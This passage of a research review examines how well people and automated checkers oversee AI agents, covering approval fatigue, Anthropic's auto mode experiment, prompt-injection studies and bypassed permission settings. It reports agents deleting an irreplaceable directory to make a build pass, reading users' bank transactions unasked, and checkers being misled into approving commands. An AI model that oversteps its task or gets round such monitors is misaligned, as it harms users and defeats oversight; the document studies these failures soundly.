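The content of the log matters too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, with complete records that included every input to each part of the system. Models found the decisive step in about 30% of the runs. Accuracy fell to 17% when the models saw only what the agents had written, without the inputs or the description of the system. Even with the complete records, the experts didn't fully agree on the step either (0.64 on a similar scale, before they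 discussed the difficult cases). A company that stores only an agent's outputs therefore makes its logs harder to judge, however well it displays them.

The mistakes a reader finds in an agent's log are often harmless. In a sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run. The agent later repaired 62% of the errors other than the one critical error in each run. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake. A reviewer who refuses approval at the first sign of an error will therefore delay a lot of acceptable work. Reviewers who have seen many harmless errors may also approve an action despite a serious one.

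An agent can also cause serious harm in a run that is scored as a success. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The build then worked, and the benchmark scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. A reviewer at a pause point before the deletion would have seen a plausible reason and a command that did what the agent said, but the log didn't show what was in the directory.

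All these scores treat the annotators' choice of decisive step as correct. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested that choice in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent from many points in each run, and measured how often it still succeeded from there. The decisive step is the one where the chance of success falls most. The method took an average of 331 restarts per run.

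Four models, including the recent GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, then read the logs and tried to name the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. At about two thirds of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all. The test is harsh, because in many runs the chance of success declined gradually and no single step caused the failure. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs the researchers had mixed in. Some of those runs may have contained a real mistake that the agent later repaired, but a checker that flags most successful runs would overwhelm a reviewer with alarms.

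One person with a software-engineering background read 40 of the same logs, 30 from failed runs and 10 from successful ones, without knowing which were which. They identified the decisive step in only two of the failed runs, and ten of the steps they marked as mistakes came when the run was already lost. However, they reported a mistake in 23 of the failed runs and only 1 of the successful ones.

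That second result is closer to what a reviewer has to do. Someone deciding on a payment has to recognise that it shouldn't go out, but doesn't have to find the exact entry where the run went wrong. By that measure, the annotator let 23% of bad runs pass and accepted 90% of good ones, about as good as the volunteers with the Ledger. One person and 40 logs are too few to establish a rate, and the logs came from coding tasks, not payments. Still, low scores for finding the exact step probably make human review look worse than it is. They are a better guide to how much a model meant to locate the problem can help a reviewer.

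### When one request in a hundred is bad

Half the requests in the Ledger experiment were bad. An agent that made bad requests that often would not stay in use for long, so the table applies the volunteers' approval rates to 10,000 requests of which 100 are bad.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Share of refusals that are right | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55 | 825 | 5.2% | 45 hours |
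| Exact arguments | 43 | 990 | 5.4% | 65 hours |
| Full log | 32 | 1,240 | 5.2% | 107 hours |
| Ledger | 24 | 1,400 | 5.1% | 92 hours |

With the full log, reviewers would stop about 68 bad requests and refuse about 1,240 good ones. For each bad request stopped, they would spend about 95 minutes reading and hold up 18 legitimate requests. That may well be worth it for large payments, but it clearly isn't for small ones.

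The better screens barely change the share of refusals that are correct, because people who catch more bad requests also refuse more good ones. For half of the refusals to be correct, reviewers with the full log would have to still catch as many bad requests as they do now while refusing only 0.7% of good ones, compared with the 12.5% that the volunteers refused.

A second reviewer could reread all 1,305 refused requests in about 14 hours and release any that looked acceptable. If this reviewer made independent errors at the same rates as the first, wrongful refusals would drop from about 1,240 to 155, but another 22 bad requests would get through, for a total of 54. The second review should therefore bring in new evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier, because rereading the same log mostly trades wrongful refusals for wrongful approvals.

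The reading times are probably too low, because they use the median decision time as the average and the volunteers' workflows had at most 12 steps. In the AgentGUI study, answering one question about a longer run took 90 seconds even with the better display. At one such question per request, 10,000 requests would take 250 hours.

It is harder to say how the approval rates would change with professional reviewers, because none of these studies recruited people who approve payments or infrastructure changes for a living. A payments clerk might catch more than an unpaid volunteer, because the clerk knows what a normal change of bank details looks like and would answer for a loss. But the clerk may also have approved thousands of harmless requests and be under pressure to keep suppliers paid, which could make them miss more. Attention also declines over a long session, and the volunteers made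 only 12 decisions each.

Rarity alone could also change the rates, even for a reviewer who stays alert. Reviewers who rarely see anything wrong will want stronger evidence before they refuse a request than reviewers who find a problem in half of them, so they will approve more requests, both sound and faulty ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It separates the ability to tell good from bad, written *d*′, from the amount of suspicion that a person needs before refusing. With *g* and *u* again standing for the legitimate and unsafe approval rates,

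*d*′ = *z*(*g*) − *z*(*u*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the full log, *d*′ is *z*(0.875) − *z*(0.325), or 1.15 + 0.45 = 1.60. Now suppose that reviewers keep this ability but refuse only 3% of good requests, because delays annoy people and nearly every refusal turns out to be wrong. *z*(0.97) is 1.88, so *z*(*u*) must be 0.28, which corresponds to an unsafe approval rate of 61%. Of the 10,000 requests, reviewers would wrongly refuse about 300 instead of 1,240, and they would approve 61 of the 100 bad ones instead of 32.

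## Experiments on noticing a dangerous action during work

Participants in the log-reading experiments only had to judge requests. In practice, an approval request often interrupts someone doing other work, and nearly every request is harmless. Experiments closer to those conditions have mostly found that people catch a much smaller share of dangerous actions.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

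*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts as they came up. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

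The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Anthropic tested "auto mode", a checker in Claude Code that uses a language model to allow or block actions, on the same commands. It blocked 937 (89%).

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals for the testers and the checker, along with the figures of 800 and 6. The other figures are calculated by subtraction. Together, a tester and the checker would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the checker alone.

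Testers added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the checker. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, rather than six. Multiplying the miss rates of an automatic checker and a human reviewer could therefore underestimate how many dangerous commands will get past both.

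Testers' catch rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described the same decline in themselves, saying they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. But fatigue explains only a small part of Anthropic's result, because even early in a session the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because Anthropic gives no group sizes or margins of error for the two figures, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

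Rarity doesn't fully explain the result either. Full-log reviewers who refuse only 3% of good requests would still catch 39% of bad ones, according to the signal detection estimate. The testers caught about a third of that. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, but if that was also 3%, the refusal rate for permission prompts in real use, then *d*′ is *z*(0.97) − *z*(0.864), or 1.88 − 1.10 = 0.78. That is half the value for the volunteers with the full log. The testers may have had too little information to judge the command, or they may not have read it.

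### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells the checker and published the experiment in the post that announced it as the default for most subscribers. That is a reason to want someone independent to repeat the experiment, although modest design flaws could not explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The swapped command was also unrelated to what the agent was doing, which could have made it easier to notice than a real bad action, since those often look like a sensible next step.

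The most important detail for designing approval screens is that the prompt showed testers only a command, without the instruction behind it, its effect or the supporting evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Anthropic's experiment is therefore strong evidence against bare command prompts during long sessions. It doesn't show how often a supervisor using the approval sheet proposed earlier would catch the Northfield payment, but it gives no reason to assume that a good sheet would be enough on its own.

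### The checker's false alarms

The experiment produced no false-alarm rate for either the checker or the testers, and without one the 89% means little. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives figures for an older version of the checker.

That version works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no for each action and errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again and reasons before deciding. The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action.

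| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The second comes from just 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

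At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 commands were bad, the checker would stop about 83 and block about 40 harmless ones. About two in three blocks would be right, compared with about one in twenty refusals by the volunteers who read full logs. The comparison is biased toward the checker because the volunteers had to judge subtler requests. False alarms are also less disruptive with the checker because the agent gets the reason for the block and usually finds another way, and a person hears about it only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

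In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", for example, wants a proposed code change tidied but hasn't given permission to overwrite the project's history. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that varied how specific the instruction was and how far the damage could spread. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions labelled dangerous (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). This is a second-hand account, and a language model did much of the labelling, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Still, a checker that catches nine out of ten obviously dangerous commands may do far worse when the danger depends on what the user meant.

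People may have more to add in those cases than the six extra commands suggest, because the person who gave the instruction knows what they meant it to cover. Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. In both posts, the company advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

### Flawed code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a different failure, in which people check the agent's work but still miss the fault. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one task had correct code from the agent, one had code with a fault that the supplied checks caught, and one had code with a "silent defect", a fault that the checks didn't catch. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

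Participants easily spotted the visible failures because a comment beside the failed checks described the problem. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). This rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. It also rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, although each of those groups had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

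Few participants simply waved the code through. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the supplied checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the effort went wrong:

| Step reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did any additional checking | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
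| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the fault. A charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, people had output that revealed the defect but didn't realize what it meant.

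Participants' confidence ratings did not help identify missed defects. Of the 43 missed defects, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with each person's usual rating. A company that asks reviewers how sure they are would therefore learn little about which approvals to recheck.

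Eye tracking didn't help much either. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who fixed the defect moved their eyes less often than people who missed it. But among the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed another, their eyes came to rest more times per minute on the task where they fixed it. Heart and breathing measurements showed no reliable difference. The clearest difference was in time: participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair, so requiring a minimum reading time wouldn't necessarily help people catch more defects.

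A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result is only suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

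These participants had no time limit, and two out of three tasks contained a fault, so 39% is probably a high estimate for a reviewer who faces equally well-hidden faults in a queue of mostly sound requests.

### When the agent itself is misled

An attacker can also turn the agent against its user, for example with instructions hidden in a document. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents and asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those who saw a warning once at the start, 8.6% had noticed something or weren't sure, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25.0% of those whose work was interrupted by an alert. Only 2.7% of all participants correctly identified the attack. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes for the three warnings, so the ranking of the warnings is less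 certain than the low overall rate of noticing.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed people recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, dealing with manipulative web pages. Viewers could pause the recording or skip ahead to reject what the agent was doing. Compared with people who did the tasks themselves, viewers avoided 10 of 16 kinds of manipulation more often, four equally often and two less often. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for settings preselected against the user's interest, but fell from 40% to 25% for pages that forced users to register.

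The viewers did better even though they did not recognise more manipulation. They reported none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when people worked alone. They often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which avoids many traps but would also stop a lot of legitimate work. Several looked only at the item the agent had picked, not the alternatives. An approval prompt that shows one payee or one command may narrow a reviewer's attention in the same way.

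### Rare targets and automation bias

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools among pictures of other objects, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

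The effect has replicated well, including among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted mammograms with known diagnoses into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there and 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer. In follow-up experiments, people who missed more rare targets also raised fewer false alarms, which means much of the change is in how much evidence they require before reporting a target, as the signal detection estimate assumed.

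The cause is less settled than the effect. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, the effect almost disappeared. Some misses are evidently hasty keypresses that people regret a moment later. Wolfe's group then found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. This suggests that an easy precaution is to hold each payment for a few minutes after the reviewer approves it, so that the reviewer can withdraw the approval.

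Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Students with an automatic aid missed about 40% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without one missed about 3%. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues similarly found that very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of images correctly when a suggestion presented as coming from an AI was right, but fewer than half when it was wrong. The size of the bias varies greatly between tasks, but expertise doesn't remove it.

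Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that both this bias and the loss of skill through disuse apply to people who oversee agents. They draw on earlier research and report no new experiment. Reading a log differs from searching a picture, so the percentages from the older studies don't apply to approvals. The effect probably runs in the same direction, which fits the experience of Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command in a session of harmless ones.

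### Remedies for approval fatigue

Researchers propose safeguards more often than they test them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction at important moments, training in recognising fatigue, and rotation of reviewers, but they don't test any of these.

**Seeded test cases.** A company can hide fake bad requests among the real ones and tell reviewers afterwards which they missed. In airport security, X-ray software does this by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. Anthropic's swapped prompt was also a seeded case, but Anthropic used it only to measure the testers and gave them no feedback that might have made them more careful.

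*Looks Fine to Me* comes closest to a test of feedback with agents. Before the second round, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so Dissanayake and colleagues can't rule out that practice alone produced the gain. And if one correct task is enough to erase the effect of a failure, a seeded case every few weeks will do little for vigilance.

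Seeding is better supported as a way to measure how good reviewers are. To measure a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, a company needs about 96 seeded cases. At one per hundred real requests, that takes 9,600 real requests, so a small team would have to seed fake requests more often or accept a less precise estimate. The software must also prevent approved fake requests from running.

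**Forced reasons** require the reviewer to write down why the action is acceptable before the "approve" button works. None of these experiments tried this with agents. The many generic checks in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that reviewers would fill an empty box with "checked, looks fine". A specific question such as "Which document other than the email confirms account 4471?" is harder to answer without looking. Making people stop isn't enough on its own, since three quarters of the participants Li and colleagues interrupted with an alert still noticed nothing.

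**Fewer requests.** Batch review is one way to reduce the number of approval requests, but the closest experiment with agents, by Yan, tested standing rules and screening by a model instead. Standing rules did worse than case-by-case approval. The table gives the results for both methods and for case-by-case approval.

| | Person decides everything | Model screens first | Person's own standing rules |
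|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model's screening worked as intended, allowing eight harmless actions and sending the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. This raised the share of prompts that involved overreach from seven in eighteen to seven in ten, but people approved slightly more of the overreach than when they decided on every action.

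Eighteen prompts in under two and a half minutes may be too few to cause fatigue, which would leave little for screening to reduce. The overreach was also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, so the two catch rates are hard to compare. It included a $12 travel insurance policy and a call to the airport, which some participants may have wanted. Even so, about 40% of the people who saw the agent's request to read their bank transactions after screening approved it, although nobody had asked the agent to read them. Screening saves reviewers time, but on this evidence a company can't rely on it to improve their judgement.

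**Rotation** hasn't been tested directly with agents either, but Anthropic's figures suggest a limit on how much it could help. If fresh testers had answered every prompt, and if the decline comes from fatigue, the catch rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. The gain is larger when a fresh reviewer replaces someone past their fiftieth prompt. Under the earlier cost example's assumptions, a pause is worth its cost above about $11,700 if the reviewer catches 17% of bad actions, but only above about $39,900 if the reviewer catches 5%.

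## What usage data from deployed agents show

Companies that sell coding agents can see how customers respond to approval requests during real work, across far more decisions than any experiment could collect. Their records show how often people approve, but usually nobody has checked which requests should have been refused. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell an automatic alternative to approval requests.

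### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97% and took this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

People could approve 97% of requests whether they review them carefully or not at all. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad and people refuse 30, they may have refused all 10 bad requests and 20 good ones, or 30 good requests and none of the bad ones.

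Irreversible commands seem to be rare in coding work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched their 355,942 logged tool calls for commands such as recursive deletions and forced pushes, which overwrite a project's shared history, and found 1,148 (0.3%). This figure doesn't measure how common bad requests are, because many of the logged calls, such as reading a file, normally need no approval, and some of the irreversible commands were presumably what the user wanted. The search would also miss a command that sends private data out.

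Even a good reviewer can have a very high approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that OpenAI uses to review requests from its coding agent, Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. In a snapshot of use inside OpenAI, the reviewing model approved 713 of 720 requests (99%). In a separate test, the reviewing model refused 90.3% of artificial cases where an agent overstepped its instructions.

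The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that people became less careful either. Anthropic doesn't say which users or periods the two figures cover, and some people who answered prompts in March may have switched to auto mode by August.

Evidence of inattention has to come from other sources, mainly the experiment in which testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests and let them choose several answers. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That would be a sensible way to divide attention if people reliably recognized such requests, but Anthropic's testers mostly didn't.

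### Plans and single permissions

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, but only 3% of requests for a single permission. Users evidently don't approve every request. The difference is also a reason to try asking for approval of larger units of work, since a plan shows what a command is for.

Sending plans back more often doesn't show that people are better at finding danger in them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who described drafting plans with the agent over several rounds and asking why it wanted a particular structure. For them, sending a plan back is an ordinary part of design. A plan also contains more to disagree with than one command, and it is easy to change because the agent hasn't started. Anthropic planted a dangerous step only in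 single prompts, so comparing people's attention would require a test with the same step in both plans and single prompts.

Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed then treated the approved plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, which is risky because agents often depart from their plans. An infrastructure plan like the one for the shop's database is safer to approve, because software can run only the exact commands that were approved. But a list of commands is harder to read than a plan in prose, and people may not push back on it 39% of the time.

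Most of the 15 products with runtime approval that Wang and colleagues surveyed request approval for each command or call, and few request it for a whole plan. Devin, a coding agent, is an exception that requests approval for the plan and then for the finished code change.

### Allow rules and bypassed checks

Many people have stopped answering approval prompts altogether. The table shows Anthropic's figures for Claude Code. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system.

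| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Users who have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% |

The rules are often very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. These may be shares of all users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule has in effect switched the prompts off, or only of users with a rule, in which case about half have. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

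Commands that run this way don't count towards the 97%, because nobody is asked about them, so the approval rate leaves out the people who have given up reviewing. OpenAI has the same problem. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards off.

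Short experiments may not reveal this behaviour. In Yan's study, people who wrote standing rules before a simulated session of about two minutes mostly chose "ask", whereas Claude Code's users write their rules after they have spent time responding to the prompts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' oversight of agents changed with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

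The rise in automatic approval has other possible explanations. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, and Anthropic notes, in The Greek Courier's reprint of the study (2026), that some users may simply have been adjusting the product to their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

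People can also step in only if they are watching the agent. The developers in the 17 interviews rarely watched their agents work, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Afterwards they often relied on passing tests or a quick skim to check the work, and they tended to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject. One developer had released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

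These interviews date from July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the interviewers' employer, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, which need less watching. In the *Let the Agent Do It?* survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, though 40.2% also said they let agents run with little monitoring. A late interruption usually does little harm when an agent is changing a local copy of code, but when it is making a payment, the money has already gone.

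### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has published one comparison of outcomes under manual approval and under its checker in real use. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7 on the ten-point severity scale.

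Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison could mislead if the software flags the two kinds of session at different rates. For example, 10,000 sessions of each kind might include 24 with serious unrequested harm. If the software caught all 24 in each mode, but flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The software might flag auto mode sessions more often because they run longer without a pause, or because attempts that the checker blocked also look suspicious. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, so outsiders can't tell whether this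 happened.

Users also chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have worked on riskier systems or been newer to the product. Broad allow rules stay in force under manual approval, but auto mode sets them aside, so some of the harm in "manually approved" sessions may have come from commands that no person saw. That would still favour auto mode as people use it, but it wouldn't be evidence that reviewers approved the harm.

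Using a model as the grader may also bias the result. If the grader, like the checker, tends to infer consent that the user never gave, it will label some of the checker's misses as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or any comparison of the model's grades with human ones. Like the tester experiment, the result suggests that auto mode is safer, but it can't establish by how much.

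### What human review costs

People arguing for less review in banking often cite a figure from the consulting firm McKinsey. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB writes that McKinsey "found" that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent.

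McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, the original source, says that token costs (the charges for using the model) are frequently 20 to 25% of the variable costs for such a task, while oversight accounts for 70 to 75%. McKinsey names no banks and gives no sample or method, so the split is better read as a consultant's estimate than as a finding.

The figure is also a share of total cost, so it can rise without any extra work for reviewers. If a task costs $1 in tokens and $3 in review, review is 75% of the total. If the price of tokens then halves, review rises to 86%. The figure leaves out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and maintenance. "Oversight" may also include checks after the fact, so the figure doesn't give the cost of pause points alone.

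For opening bank accounts, McKinsey would expect experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. If that also held for customer service, each review would cost roughly 20 times as much as the tokens for one run. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need review and each review is simpler. But it also estimates that agents could cut the total cost of opening an account from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four teams of people still providing oversight.

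Pan wants banks to collect evidence on where reviewers catch material problems and where they only add delay. He accepts that some checkpoints are worth keeping for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

### The case for automatic checks

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that automatic checks should be compared with how people respond to approval prompts, since few people review every command carefully. Anthropic says the prompts require people to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day while they are busy with something else.

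Trębacz and colleagues go further and argue that the prompts reduce security. Frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions or write rules that are far too broad, and the rest approve commands they don't understand. A checker removes much of the reason to do this. In auto mode, users with a rule that allows all Python commands get more scrutiny than before, because the checker reviews commands that the rule would have let through.

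They also argue that an agent trained to finish a task may come to treat requests for approval as obstacles. A separate model that only judges proposed actions doesn't have that incentive, and engineers can test and improve it separately.

Automatic review also greatly reduces interruptions. In the OpenAI snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewing model refused seven of those. Codex found a safer way to proceed in four cases and asked the user in the other three. The median response time for the simplest screen in the Ledger experiment was about 16 seconds. At that rate, 720 prompts would take more than three hours, and three would take under a minute. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and say the proportions depend on the setting. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewing model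 can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, but this may be because the most enthusiastic developers adopted it first. In tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside company, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without the checker, so the models' own resistance explains most of this result. In tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, the checker missed 12% of artificial attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.

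Trębacz and colleagues don't claim that their system guarantees security. Human and automated testers misled it into approving commands without the user's consent. It also doesn't monitor what the agent does inside the sandbox, and the researchers warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Some of the most enthusiastic users still make certain decisions themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns auto mode off for work on live cloud infrastructure and checks each call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured the checker not to approve emails or messages to other people.

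This matches Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anthropic wrote in its earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The case for automatic checks therefore applies mainly to routine prompts, such as the hundredth request to run a script on a developer's laptop, and much less to the shop's request to delete a column from its orders table.

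### Why payments may differ

None of these approval rates come from payments. In coding, the person approving an action usually gave the agent its task, wants it finished and can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version. In a payments team, the reviewer may be a separate checker who sees fewer requests, each moving money that may be hard to recover.

As with the volunteers who read logs, it's hard to say whether payments clerks would refuse more bad requests or fewer. The figures for allow rules are the least applicable to banks, because a developer can write an allow rule in seconds, whereas a bank would normally decide centrally which payments can skip review. Whoever sets the payment limits would then be under pressure to reduce the number of prompts, and one broad exception could remove a whole class of payments from every reviewer's queue.

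## Case reports from payments and infrastructure operations

Unlike the experiments, accounts of real failures involve people doing their own jobs, with real money or data at stake. They show how an approval can fail but not how often, because nobody publishes a report on a wrong payment that a checker refused. Many of these accounts also come from the company at fault. The bank cases below involve no AI agent, but the people in them faced the same kind of decision as someone reviewing an agent's action.

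### The Revlon payment, 2020

Citigroup's bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. In August 2020, it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent $900 million, according to Lake (2025) in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. The extra money was the loan's principal, which wasn't due yet.

The trial court's judgment of February 2021, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, explains how three people missed the error. The bank's loan software had no easy way to pay only this interest, so staff entered a full repayment and tried to redirect the principal to an internal account. The redirection required entries in three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal", but the contractor who prepared the payment filled in only "principal". A second contractor, who checked the entry, and a manager at the bank, who gave the final approval, also believed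 that one field was enough.

Before the release, the software warned that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. The same warning would have appeared on a correct payment, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

Displaying the total next to the expected $7.8 million would very probably have exposed the mistake. A fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have missed it too, because they would have learned the same wrong rule.

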